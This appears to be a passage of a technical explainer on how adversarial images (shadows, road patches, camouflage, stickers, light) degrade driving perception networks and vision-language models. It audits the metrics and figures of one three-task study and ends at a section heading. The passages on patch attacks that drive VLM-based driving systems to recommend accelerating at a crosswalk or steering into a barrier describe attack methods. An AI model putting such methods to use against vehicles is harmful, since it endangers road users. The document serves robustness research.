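# How driving perception networks lose accuracy, F1 and precision on adversarial images they were not trained on

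## The three perception tasks and how their scores are computed

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns camera images into information about the road. A planning module uses that information to choose a manoeuvre, and a control module then works the steering, throttle and brakes. Many systems divide perception among task-specific neural networks, each trained for one job, such as reading traffic signs, following the lane or finding other vehicles. These networks make few mistakes on ordinary test photographs but many on adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered so that the network gets them wrong while a person would still get them right. The networks do worst when their training included nothing like the alteration.

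How much a network's performance drops depends on the attack and on which score the researchers report. In a worked example below, the same set of wrong answers lowers one score by 5 percentage points and another by 48.

### Inputs and outputs

A sign classifier takes a small image, usually cropped to a single sign, and returns one label from a fixed list, which has 43 entries in the standard German benchmark. The network scores each class and reports the one with the highest score. It cannot abstain, so an attack that prevents the correct answer always produces the label of another sign.

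A lane detector takes an image from the front of the car and returns the positions of the lane lines, which the car uses to steer. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function from an image to K lane positions and sorts existing designs into five families. Some label every pixel as lane or not lane, some pick the most likely lane position in each row of the image, and some estimate the coefficients of a curve directly. Some studies don't test whether the network can locate the lines. *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) instead scores the network on whether it correctly classifies road images as straight, left or right, so its percentages aren't comparable to percentages of correctly placed lane points.

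A vehicle detector takes an image of a whole street scene and returns a list of possible vehicles, which may be empty. Each entry has a rectangle around the possible vehicle, a class, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards entries below a chosen confidence threshold, so a vehicle can be missing from the output even though the network detected it with low confidence.

### The image collections

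Most sign experiments use the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has more than 50,000 images in 43 classes of unequal size (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *The German traffic sign recognition benchmark*). Its American counterpart, LISA, has 47 sign types and 7,855 annotations on 6,610 video frames, according to UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page. The lane datasets are TuSimple, a set of highway scenes, and CULane, which has over 130,000 images. Zhang and colleagues count about 72% of CULane's images as difficult because of conditions such as congested traffic and glare.

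CARLA is a driving simulator, and each study that uses it renders its own images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues rendered 8,000 for the lane task and 10,000 for the vehicle task. The simulator lets researchers change a car's paint while keeping everything else in the image the same. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench*, a benchmark of attacks on object detectors, that two real photographs of a plain car and a painted car never match exactly in viewing angle and shadow, and that these differences alone can cause a network to make mistakes.

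Rendered images are less realistic than real ones, and Zhang and colleagues measured some of the effect. A lane network that they trained on rendered images scored an F1 of 91.56% on real TuSimple test images, against 96.77% for the same design trained on TuSimple itself. On CULane, the corresponding scores were 69.32% and 76.68%. F1 was therefore about 5 to 7 points lower with rendered training images, before any attack.

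### Adversarial examples

MohajerAnsari and colleagues give the usual definition. For an image $I$ and a network $f$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$I_{adv}=I+\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\qquad f(I_{adv})\neq f(I).$$

Here $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the change and $\epsilon$ is the largest size the attacker allows. The formula fits the subject imperfectly because it requires only that the output change. If the network was wrong about $I$ to begin with, the changed output may be correct. The formula also assumes a change too small to notice, whereas the three attacks in the paper's experiments (a shadow on a sign, a dirty patch on the road, a camouflage pattern on a car) are all in plain view. These images still count as adversarial because a person reads the scene correctly.

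Lian and colleagues divide attacks by the moment at which the change enters. A digital attack edits the image after the camera has taken it. A physical attack changes the object beforehand, with paint, a sticker or a beam of light, and the camera then photographs the result. In their notation the network receives

$$x+T_{P2D}\big(T_{D2P}(\delta)\big),$$

where $T_{D2P}$ stands for the step from computer file to physical object (printing or painting) and $T_{P2D}$ for the step back through the lens. Each step distorts the pattern, and distance, angle and weather distort it further, so a pattern that works as a file may fail on the street. Many experiments on "physical" attacks never leave the computer: the researchers render the camouflaged car or paste the shadow into a photograph. That is reasonable as a first test, but it leaves out some or all of the distortion.

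The attacker finds $\delta$ by optimisation. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and can use them to calculate which pixel changes make the wrong output more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the weights. If the attacker can still send images to the network and see its outputs, they can adjust $\delta$ after each one. Otherwise, the attacker optimises $\delta$ against a different network and hopes it also works on the target.

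An adversarial image's source model is the network the attacker optimised it against, and the image's success against any other network is called transfer. Researchers often test every network in a comparison on one fixed set of adversarial images. If network A was the source model, the images target A's weaknesses. Network B may then score better because it is more robust or only because it differs from A, and results on the fixed set do not show which. An adaptive attack removes this ambiguity because the attacker optimises it afresh against each network and any defence around it, but it takes much more computing time.

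### Three meanings of "unseen"

Papers on robustness often say that a network faced "unseen" attacks, and the word covers three situations.

The weakest sense of "not trained on" is new images of a known attack. For example, engineers might train a classifier on signs with shadows and test it on other signs with shadows. On GTSRB, even the images may not be truly new. Ruhr University Bochum's *GTSRB dataset* page explains that the training images come in tracks of 30 shots of one physical sign, so a random split of them puts near-copies of the same sign on both sides.

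The next case is a new kind of attack, where the engineers train on clean images, or on shadows, and test on stickers. This case matters most for a car on a public road, since no manufacturer can train on an alteration that nobody has thought of yet. The term "unseen attack", used without a qualifier, should refer to this case.

In the last usage, "unseen" means that the attacker built the images without access to the network under test, whatever the network was trained on. If a classifier trained on shadows faces shadows from an attacker who has never queried it, the attack is unseen in this sense but not in the previous one. MohajerAnsari and colleagues made their adversarial images from the test pictures and used none in training, so both the images and the kinds of attack were new to the networks. They also describe the attacks as black-box.

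### One confusion matrix, before and after

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a car, every answer falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a car that the network reports, a false negative (FN) a car that it misses, a false positive (FP) a report with no car behind it, and a true negative (TN) an empty road correctly left empty. The table of these counts is a confusion matrix, and four scores come from it:

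$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of the network's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars present that it detects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the lower of the two than to the higher.

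In a hypothetical test of 200 images, 100 show a car and 100 show an empty road. An attacker camouflages the cars and leaves the other images unchanged.

| | Clean | Under attack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 96 | 48 | |
| False negatives | 4 | 52 | |
| False positives | 6 | 6 | |
| True negatives | 94 | 94 | |
| Accuracy | 190/200 = 95.0% | 142/200 = 71.0% | 24.0 |
| Precision | 96/102 = 94.1% | 48/54 = 88.9% | 5.2 |
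| Recall | 96/100 = 96.0% | 48/100 = 48.0% | 48.0 |
| F1 | 192/202 = 95.0% | 96/154 = 62.3% | 32.7 |

The network now misses more than half of the cars, but precision hardly changes because most of its remaining detections are correct. Accuracy falls half as much as recall, since half of the test images show unattacked, empty roads. An attack that made the network detect cars where there are none would lower precision but leave recall steady.

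Precision also depends on how many empty roads the researchers include. If they include 1,000 instead of 100 and the false-alarm rate stays at 6%, false positives rise from 6 to 60. The same attack then lowers precision from 61.5% to 44.4%, a drop of 17 points instead of 5. The number of empty roads doesn't affect recall.

### Scoring boxes

A detector has to find a vehicle and also place it. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the placing. For a predicted box $A$ and a true box $B$,

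$$IoU=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)},$$

which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Two boxes of 100 by 50 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 4,000 pixels out of a combined 6,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With a shift of 40 pixels it is 0.43. Evaluators commonly require at least 0.5 for a true positive, and under that rule the second box costs the network twice, once as a false positive and once as a missed car. Lane benchmarks apply precision and recall in much the same spirit, with matching rules of their own.

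Vehicle detection has no natural count of true negatives, because nobody can list every box that a detector correctly did not draw. Accuracy for a vehicle detector therefore has to be computed over another unit, such as whole images with and without a car.

Detection studies mostly report average precision (AP). The evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and notes the precision each time recall reaches a new level. AP is the mean of those precisions:

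$$AP=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_i,\qquad mAP=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}AP_c,$$

with $n$ recall levels and $C$ classes; mAP is the mean over the classes. Say a scene holds three cars, and the detector's four boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right. Precision is 1 when it has found the first car, 1 at the second, and 3/4 at the third, for an AP of 0.92. After an attack the order is wrong, right, wrong, right, and the third car never turns up. The precisions are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and AP falls to 0.33. AP can fall even when every car keeps its box, if the attack pushes the confidence of right boxes below that of wrong ones. Lian and colleagues argue for mean average recall as the better measure of physical attacks, which makes sense for camouflage, whose whole purpose is to make objects go unreported.

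### Attack success rate

Papers about attacks tend to report how often the attack worked, and they do not agree on what counts. Lian and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) through whichever metric $M$ is in use:

$$ASR=1-\frac{M_{attack}}{M_{clean}}.$$

For the camouflaged cars above, this gives 50% if $M$ is recall, 25% if it is accuracy and 6% if it is precision. Other studies count successful attacks directly, which here gives 52 of 100 cars, or 48 of the 96 that the network detected before the attack (assuming the four it missed at first stay missed). A stricter measure for signs counts an attack as successful only if the network reports one particular wrong sign, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign. A success rate is therefore hard to convert back into an accuracy unless the paper gives both its definition of success and the clean score.

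### Averages over many classes

With 43 kinds of sign, there are 43 precisions and 43 recalls. For class $i$, precision is the share of images the network labels $i$ that really are $i$, and recall is the share of real $i$ images that the network labels $i$. The researcher has to average these to get a single figure. The documentation for *recall_score*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, lists the options. The macro average is the plain mean over classes. The weighted average weights each class by its support, the number of test images that belong to it.

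The choice between macro and weighted averaging matters on GTSRB because its classes are so unbalanced. If an attack cuts recall on one class from 100% to zero, macro recall falls by 1/43, or 2.3 percentage points, whichever class it is. Weighted recall falls by that class's share of the images, so losing a rare warning sign may barely lower it.

A message in the scikit-learn mailing list thread *Micro average in classification report* reproduces a small example from the library's documentation. Five items have the true classes 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, and the classifier predicts 0, 0, 2, 2, 1.

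| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Macro average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 1 | 1 | 3 | | |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Three of the five answers are right, so accuracy is 0.60, the same as weighted recall. That is no accident. Write $n_i$ for the support of class $i$, $N$ for the total and $TP_i$ for the correct answers in class $i$. Then

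$$\text{weighted recall}=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{N}\cdot\frac{TP_i}{n_i}$$

$$=\frac{\sum_i TP_i}{N}=\text{accuracy}.$$

Weighted-average recall equals accuracy because the supports cancel, provided each image has exactly one true label and receives exactly one answer. *Dynamic Adaptive Optimization for Effective Sentiment Analysis Fine-Tuning on Large Language Models* (2024) writes out the same proof, and the scikit-learn documentation mentions the result. In a table of weighted averages, the recall column therefore repeats the accuracy column, so a 40-point fall in both is a single finding.

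The macro F1 in the table is 0.49, lower than both macro precision (0.50) and macro recall (0.56). It differs from the harmonic mean of those two averages, 0.53, because the library computes F1 for each class and then averages the results.

Macro F1 is computed in two ways, often under the same name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" (F1 for each class, then the mean) and "F1 of averages" (mean precision and mean recall, then F1). They prove that the F1 of averages is always at least as high as the averaged F1, that the two are equal only when precision equals recall in every class, and that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes is even. For 43 classes, the limit is slightly lower. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) adds that the F1 of averages is harder to interpret because it cannot be broken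 down into contributions from single classes.

The gap between averaged F1 and the F1 of averages widens when most errors go in one direction, which a successful attack can easily cause. One of Opitz and Burst's matrices has 10,200 items in two classes. The classifier labels 200 correctly and assigns the other 10,000, all from the second class, to the first. Accuracy is 2%, averaged F1 is 0.02, and the F1 of averages is 0.505. They also construct a pair of classifiers whose ranking reverses depending on the formula. They recommend that researchers use averaged F1 or, at the very least, state which formula they used.

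In the camouflage example, the way F1 is calculated matters less but still changes the size of the drop. F1 for the class "car" drops by 32.7 points. If "no car" is treated as a second class, the average of the two classes' F1 scores drops by 25.6 points, while the F1 computed from their average precision and average recall drops by 21.3.

Readers can infer some of these choices from published tables. In the lane results of MohajerAnsari and colleagues, accuracy and recall are identical to two decimals, at 90.91% on clean images and 50.51% under attack. Support-weighted averaging makes the two equal, as does unweighted averaging over classes of equal size. The F1 under attack, 44.86%, is lower than both the precision of 47.66% and the recall, so it must be an average of per-class values, because the harmonic mean of the two would lie between them. The reported F1 drops by 46.0 points under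 attack, whereas the harmonic mean of the table's precision and recall drops by 42.1.

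## One study of all three tasks: a sign classifier, a lane network and a vehicle detector

Most experiments on adversarial driving images attack one task at a time, but *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) covers signs, lanes and vehicles and reports the same metrics for each. It is the revised version of the June 2025 study introduced above as *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks*. The paper is mainly about vision-language models (VLMs), large general models that take an image and a written question and answer in words, and it includes the task-specific networks for comparison. Several of the published numbers contradict one another, so the drops need some checking before anyone relies on them.

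### Data, networks and attacks

The sign images come from GTSRB, which has 43 classes, although the paper lists 42. For lanes, the team rendered 6,000 training and 2,000 test images in CARLA from the driver's position and labelled each with the next move, as straight, left or right. For vehicles, they rendered 7,000 training and 3,000 test images, some with a car and some without, in varied weather and at various distances, and marked each car with a bounding box.

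The team trained four task-specific networks on these images. YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small classified signs, CLRerNet detected lane lines, and YOLOv5-dt detected vehicles. YOLOv5 is a popular family of fast detectors, with versions for classification (cls) and detection (dt). ViT-small is a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates each patch to the others. The paper does not explain how the team turned CLRerNet's lane lines into one of three answers.

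Each task has its own attack, taken from earlier work. The sign attack is a triangular shadow, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Shadows can be Dangerous*. The lane attack is a patch that looks like dirt on the road, from *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020). The vehicle attack is a camouflage pattern for the car's body, from *RAUCA* (2024). None of the networks was trained on any of the three attacks.

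### The drops

The accuracy and F1 scores are as follows.

| Task | Network | Score | Clean (%) | Under attack (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | YOLOv5-cls | Accuracy | 94.88 | 55.82 | 39.06 |
| | | F1 | 93.44 | 58.10 | 35.34 |
| Signs | ViT-small | Accuracy | 96.20 | 23.12 | 73.08 |
| | | F1 | 96.36 | 23.12 | 73.24 |
| Lanes | CLRerNet | Accuracy | 90.91 | 50.51 | 40.40 |
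| | | F1 | 90.83 | 44.86 | 45.97 |
| Vehicles | YOLOv5-dt | Accuracy | 97.01 | 62.27 | 34.74 |
| | | F1 | 96.60 | 57.44 | 39.16 |

The first version of the study also gives precision and recall, including the lane figures quoted in the previous section. Under attack, the vehicle detector's precision was 51.37%, and its recall fell by 32.91 points to 64.11%.

The two sign classifiers started within 1.3 points of each other, but the same kind of attack left them almost 33 points apart. The accuracy drops of YOLOv5-cls, CLRerNet and YOLOv5-dt were within 6 points of each other, even though those three networks do different jobs. With only one or two networks per task, the study can't show whether signs are easier to attack than lanes, because the choice of network may matter more than the task. The lane result is also worse than it looks, because random guessing among three equally common answers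 would score about 33%.

The first version summarizes these results as a fall of 33% to 46%, but that range combines two different scores. The upper figure is the lane network's drop in F1 (45.97 points), and the lower is the vehicle detector's drop in recall (32.91 points). The range would be 35 to 40 points for accuracy alone and 35 to 46 for F1 alone. The text also gives 32.91 as the vehicle detector's drop in accuracy, but the table gives 34.74.

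The revised abstract gives the range as 33% to 74%, which doesn't match the revised table. That table has no recall column, and its drops run from 34.74 points to ViT-small's 73.24 points in F1, so "35 to 73 points" would be correct. The abstract's range doesn't work for relative losses either, because ViT-small lost 76% of its clean accuracy. These errors are only a point or two and don't change the main result, but the 33% is a drop in recall, not accuracy.

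### What the other columns show

The lane network's recall equals its accuracy, as explained above. The vehicle detector's recall under attack is 64.11% and its accuracy is 62.27%, so the team did not compute that recall as a support-weighted average over the two classes. They probably computed it for the class "car" alone. If so, F1 should be the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 57.04%, but the table lists 57.44%, a difference too large to come from rounding.

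ViT-small's accuracy and F1 are both 23.12% under attack, but 96.20% and 96.36% on clean images. Micro-averaging, which pools the counts of all classes before computing F1, can't explain the match, because it would make the two equal on clean images too. Either the match is a coincidence or someone copied a figure into the wrong cell of the table.

Some of the accuracies do not fit the sizes of the test sets. In a test of 2,000 images, each image is worth 0.05 percentage points, so every accuracy must end in 0 or 5 at the second decimal. The lane network's 90.91% and 50.51% do not. They match 90 and 50 correct answers out of 99, perhaps from three classes of 33 images, though larger totals or averages over several runs would also fit. Of the 24 lane accuracies that MohajerAnsari and colleagues report for vision-language models, only four end in 0 or 5, about as many as chance would produce.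 The vehicle detector's clean accuracy of 97.01% is also impossible with 3,000 images, where the nearest possible values are 97.00% and 97.03%.

A percentage is less certain when it comes from fewer images. For a score of 50.51%, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points with 2,000 images and about 10 points with 99. A 40-point drop would be too large to attribute to sampling error in either case, but a 5-point difference between two networks might not be.

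### Why the vehicle detector's precision is too low

Camouflage is supposed to stop a detector from reporting cars. An attack that did only this could not produce the scores in the table.

Precision and recall have the same numerator, $TP$, and differ only in whether false alarms ($FP$) or missed cars ($FN$) join it in the denominator. As long as the network still finds at least one car, precision is therefore lower than recall exactly when $FP>FN$. Now suppose that an attack hides $h$ cars and does nothing else. Then

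$$TP'=TP-h,\qquad FN'=FN+h,\qquad FP'=FP.$$

After the attack, the detector misses more cars but raises the same number of false alarms. If false alarms did not outnumber missed cars before the attack, they cannot afterwards, so precision cannot fall below recall.

The published clean scores make it possible to say what precision should have been. For every 100 cars in the test set, a clean recall of 97.02% means about 97 found and 3 missed, and a clean F1 of 96.60% then implies about 4 false alarms. So clean precision was slightly below clean recall, but hiding one or two more cars would have reversed the order. Under attack the detector found about 64 of the 100. With the same 4 false alarms, its precision would be

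$$\frac{64.11}{64.11+3.85}=94.3\%.$$

The reported precision is 51.37%, which requires about 61 false alarms per 100 cars.

Badly placed boxes don't explain the result, because each one adds one false alarm and one missed car, so the difference between the two counts stays the same. To produce it, the detector would have to draw several boxes for one car or report cars where there are none.

The numbers roughly fit together if the team scored whole images as "car" or "no car". About 39% of the test images would then show a car, and under attack the detector would report a car on about 39% of the empty roads, up from 2% or 3%. That would mean the attack had pushed the detector partway towards answering "car" for every image. But camouflage is applied to cars, so it shouldn't affect images of empty roads. The team may have altered the empty scenes too, changed the confidence threshold between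 the two tests, or computed precision by some other rule. The paper doesn't include enough detail to tell which. The drop in recall is the safer figure for this attack because it fits what camouflage should do. The accuracy and F1 drops both include the unexplained false alarms.

### The table of earlier results

For comparison, MohajerAnsari and colleagues list the accuracies of three networks from earlier papers. A GTSRB sign network scored 1.77% under shadows, the lane system of the open-source driver-assistance program OpenPilot scored 2.50%, and the detector YOLOv3 scored 2.52% under camouflage. These are far lower than the 23% to 62% that the team's own four networks scored under attack. All three figures appear to be 100% minus a published attack success rate.

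| Attack and target | Published success rate (%) | 100 minus that rate | Listed as accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, LISA network | 98.23 | 1.77 | 1.77, under the name of the GTSRB network |
| Shadow, GTSRB network | 90.47 | 9.53 | not listed |
| Road patch, OpenPilot | over 97.5 | under 2.5 | 2.50 |
| Camouflage, detectors | 97.48 | 2.52 | 2.52 |

The sign entry has the wrong dataset. Zhong and colleagues report an attack success rate of 98.23% on LISA, a dataset of American signs, and 90.47% on GTSRB. MohajerAnsari and colleagues quote the GTSRB figure correctly elsewhere in their paper. That rate would leave the GTSRB network with 9.53% accuracy.

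For shadows, subtracting the attack success rate from 100 is at least reasonable, because Zhong and colleagues divide the number of misclassified images by the total number of test images. The remainder is close to accuracy under attack, but on a selected set, because they first removed images in which the sign was already dark, and on LISA they kept only the 16 most common classes.

For the road patch, subtracting the attack's success rate from 100 gives the share of trials in which the car stayed in its lane. A shorter forerunner, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020), describes a patch that makes a lane-keeping system drive out of its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. The share of trials in which the car stayed in its lane isn't an accuracy, because a network could place the lines slightly wrong in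 every frame and still steer the car out, or be badly wrong in one frame and recover. So the 2.50% can't be compared with CLRerNet's 50.51%, which is the share of images with the right answer out of three.

The YOLOv3 figure depends on the definition of success. At best, it is recall, the share of vehicles the detector still found. Recall on camouflaged cars tends to be lower than an accuracy that also counts empty roads.

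The columns about defences contain two smaller errors. In the table, adversarial training raises the shadowed sign network from 1.77% to 25.57%. If the 25.57% is for GTSRB, the starting point should be 9.53%, which makes the gain 16 points instead of 24. The entry for camouflage is "No Defense Proposed", but the impact statement of *RAUCA* recommends adversarial training with the camouflage itself.

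Some of the table's figures for earlier work are success rates. Reading them as accuracies makes the team's own results look mild, because accuracy in the earlier work then seems to fall almost to zero. When they are read correctly, only the sign entry, at about 10%, is still roughly comparable.

### The comparison with vision-language models

The team tested six vision-language models: LLaVA-7B, LLaVA-13B, MoE-LLaVA, MobileVLM, Qwen-VL and NVILA-8B. Without further training, these models scored between 1.19% and 31.24% on signs and between 20.71% and 50.91% on lanes. The team then fine-tuned them on the same training images as the task-specific networks, using either a separate copy of the model for each task ("solo" mode) or a single copy for all three ("tandem" mode).

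The drops below are in percentage points of accuracy. The average drops are calculated from the published scores, with the smallest and largest drops in brackets.

| Task | Task-specific networks | Six VLMs, solo | Six VLMs, tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 39.1 and 73.1 | 12.7 (8.6 to 15.8) | 11.2 (8.0 to 15.4) |
| Lanes | 40.4 | 7.8 (0.3 to 14.3) | 8.1 (0.3 to 11.6) |
| Vehicles | 34.7 | 5.4 (0.1 to 7.1) | 5.6 (0.1 to 8.9) |
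| All three | | 8.65 | 8.28 |

The abstract gives the average decline as "under 8%", which is true only for F1. F1 falls by an average of 7.97 points in solo mode and 7.13 in tandem mode, while accuracy falls by an average of more than 8 points in both modes.

An inconsistency in the paper could also explain the claim. The table gives NVILA-8B, which the paper presents as its strongest model, an accuracy of 86.04% on shadowed signs. The introduction puts the same model about 12 points higher, "near 98%", on adversarial inputs before adversarial training. If the table's figure were 98.04%, the solo average would be 7.98 points, just under 8. But other entries in the table support 86.04%. NVILA's F1 on the same images is 87.15%, and the listed difference of 5.08 points between its solo and tandem accuracies is correct only if its solo accuracy is 86.04%.

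The ranges in the body text omit NVILA on two tasks. Their smallest drops are 4.94 points for lanes and 5.23 for vehicles, but NVILA lost only 0.26 and 0.12 points, respectively.

Even so, the largest drop for any vision-language model was 15.81 points, less than half of the smallest drop for a task-specific network. On attacked images, every fine-tuned vision-language model had an accuracy of at least 78.21%, while no task-specific network scored above 62.27%. The vision-language models are also much larger and slower. MohajerAnsari and colleagues give 100 milliseconds or less per image as the usual target for a car's perception system. On a data-centre graphics card, NVILA needed 80 milliseconds and LLaVA-7B needed 851.

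### Which models the attacks were aimed at

The gap between the two kinds of model shows that one is more robust only if the adversarial images weren't simply designed to fool the other. Checking this requires knowing the source models, which are the models used to create the images. MohajerAnsari and colleagues call all three attacks black-box but don't name a source model for any of them.

RAUCA-type camouflage needs a detector's gradients. In the extended paper, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) optimise the pattern by passing gradients back through a neural renderer to the car's surface. If the attack is black-box towards YOLOv5-dt, the gradients must have come from another detector, which would make the vehicle result a case of transfer.

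For signs, the size of the drop hints at whether the shadows were optimised against the network being tested. The original shadow attack queries its target network repeatedly, moving the shadow until the network's answer changes. Against their own GTSRB network, Zhong and colleagues needed an average of about 127 queries per success at a typical darkness. Even with the faintest shadows they tried, they fooled it on 66.73% of images. YOLOv5-cls got 44% wrong under attack, including some of the 5% it gets wrong without one. It may be more robust, or the shadows may have been optimised against something else. ViT-small got 77% wrong, which could mean that the shadows were optimised against it or that it is fragile.

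The team may also have changed the method. They describe the shadow attack as adjusting shape and opacity through a differentiable renderer. Zhong and colleagues used no gradients. They treated the darkness as given and moved the three corners of a triangle using a particle swarm, a search that updates many candidate solutions based on the best ones found so far.

All three attacks came from work on conventional networks, and the team reports no image optimised against a vision-language model. If the images exploit weaknesses of conventional networks, a model with a different design and far more training data may not share those weaknesses. NVILA's loss of 0.12 points on camouflaged vehicles, about four images in 3,000, fits this explanation.

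This kind of robustness is still useful. MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running a vision-language model alongside the existing perception networks. An attack pattern prepared for those networks alone might then fail, and the protection would last until attackers included the new model in their optimisation.

The unreported source models also affect how to interpret the drop on each task. If the adversarial images were made to fool other networks, the drops of 35 to 73 points come from transferred attacks. An adaptive attack on these same networks would probably lower their scores further.

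### Attacks aimed at vision-language models

Adversarial noise can do much less damage to a driving model when it was made for a different model. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added noise to camera images and tested DriveLM, which answers questions about driving scenes. Its accuracy on clean images was 71.43%. Noise optimised against DriveLM itself, with full access to its weights, lowered accuracy to 52.38%, a drop of 19 points. Noise made by the same method for Dolphins, another driving model, lowered DriveLM's accuracy to 66.25%, a drop of 5 points, or about a quarter as much. An overall score for Dolphins fell by 9.6 points under noise made for it and by 3.1 points under noise made for DriveLM.

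These attacks are digital. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested patches that are closer to the road attacks above. Their group overlaps with the three-task study's team. They used the CARLA simulator to place a printed pattern on a bus-shelter advertisement beside a crosswalk and on a billboard beside a highway. The targets were Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three models that recommend a driving action from images of the road.

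The optimisation needs only the model's answers. In each round, the attacker generates 20 random changes, then adds each one to the current patch and subtracts it, which gives 40 versions. The attacker tests these on the model and moves the patch in the direction that brought the answer closer to a chosen sentence. For the crosswalk, that sentence is an instruction to accelerate because the road is clear, although a pedestrian is crossing. For the highway, it is an instruction to turn right, where there is a concrete barrier. After 150 rounds, the attacker has tried about 6,000 versions of the patch. The attacker also shifts each image by a few pixels and varies its brightness and contrast so that the patch still works when conditions change.

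An attack succeeds in a given frame if the model recommends the chosen unsafe action, which is a stricter test than counting any wrong answer. The baseline is the rate of inappropriate actions without an adversarial patch.

| Model | Crosswalk (%) | Highway (%) | Combined (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 79.2 | 76.0 | 3.8 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 5.1 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 6.3 |

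The failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. At two frames per second, that is three to four seconds, so a system that ignored single odd frames would not have filtered them out.

LeapVAD uses Qwen-VL-7B, one of the six models in the three-task study, for scene understanding. In that study, Qwen-VL in solo mode lost between 5 and 13 points depending on the task. When LeapVAD faced a patch made to produce one particular bad decision, it made that decision in three frames out of four. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first study tested how well Qwen-VL classified images with a shadow or camouflage after fine-tuning on the same task, while the second tested the driving decisions of a whole system against a patch. Even so, the second result makes it hard to call such models inherently robust.

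It is unclear whether Fernandez and colleagues made a new patch for each model in the patch study. Their description of the optimisation names only Dolphins as the model that the attacker queries, but a later passage refers to querying "the VLMs". If they made a new patch for each model, all three success rates come from direct attacks. If they made every patch with Dolphins, the rates for OmniDrive and LeapVAD are transfer results, and transfer between these models would be nearly as effective as a direct attack, which would be much worse than the DriveLM experiment suggests. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) also reports effective black-box transfer across three vision-language models on real driving footage, with Dolphins holding up better than general-purpose models.

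## Traffic-sign classifiers under shadows, light and stickers

In the three-task study, two sign classifiers scored 56% and 23% on shadowed signs, but the paper did not name the model used to make the shadows. Several other sign experiments do name the model used to make their altered images, and they also cover stickers, bright light, faint pixel noise and a patch around the sign's edge. In the broadest of these experiments, four standard networks correctly classified at least 96% of clean signs but only 41% to 76% of the altered ones, even though the attacker had optimised the images against a different model.

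### What the attacker changes

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, introduced a sticker attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) to make a classifier classify a stop sign as a specific other sign, such as a 45 mph speed limit. Using their full access to the classifier's weights, they optimised each pattern over many views of the sign, including real photographs from different distances and angles, so that the same print would keep working as a car approached. The pattern stays within the sign, uses colours that a printer can reproduce, and looks like graffiti.

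The shadow attack by Zhong and colleagues multiplies the lightness of every pixel inside a triangle on the sign by a factor $k$ and leaves the colour unchanged. They used $k = 0.43$ for their main results because it was the average factor in a collection of photographs of real shadows.

In *Natural Light Can Also Be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) simulate sunlight, headlights and flashlights shining on a sign. Like Zhong and colleagues, they do not use the network's weights. They use zeroth-order optimisation, which makes small changes to the light and compares the network's outputs to find which direction of change helps the attack.

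The original success rates were high. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen in 100% of laboratory photographs and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. Stickers worked against their other classifier, GTSRB-CNN, in 80% of stationary tests and 87.5% of frames. Zhong and colleagues used real shadows to cause errors more than 95% of the time with a moving camera. Hsiao and colleagues report that their light attack worked against every real sign they evaluated.

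These rates are hard to compare with benchmark accuracy. The 84.8% comes from video frames that all show the same stop sign, so it is weak evidence about other classes. The classifiers were also modest by current standards. Eykholt and colleagues report clean accuracies of 91% for LISA-CNN and 95.7% for GTSRB-CNN. In each case, the attackers optimised the pattern against the same network they tested it on.

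### Four networks and one fixed set of images

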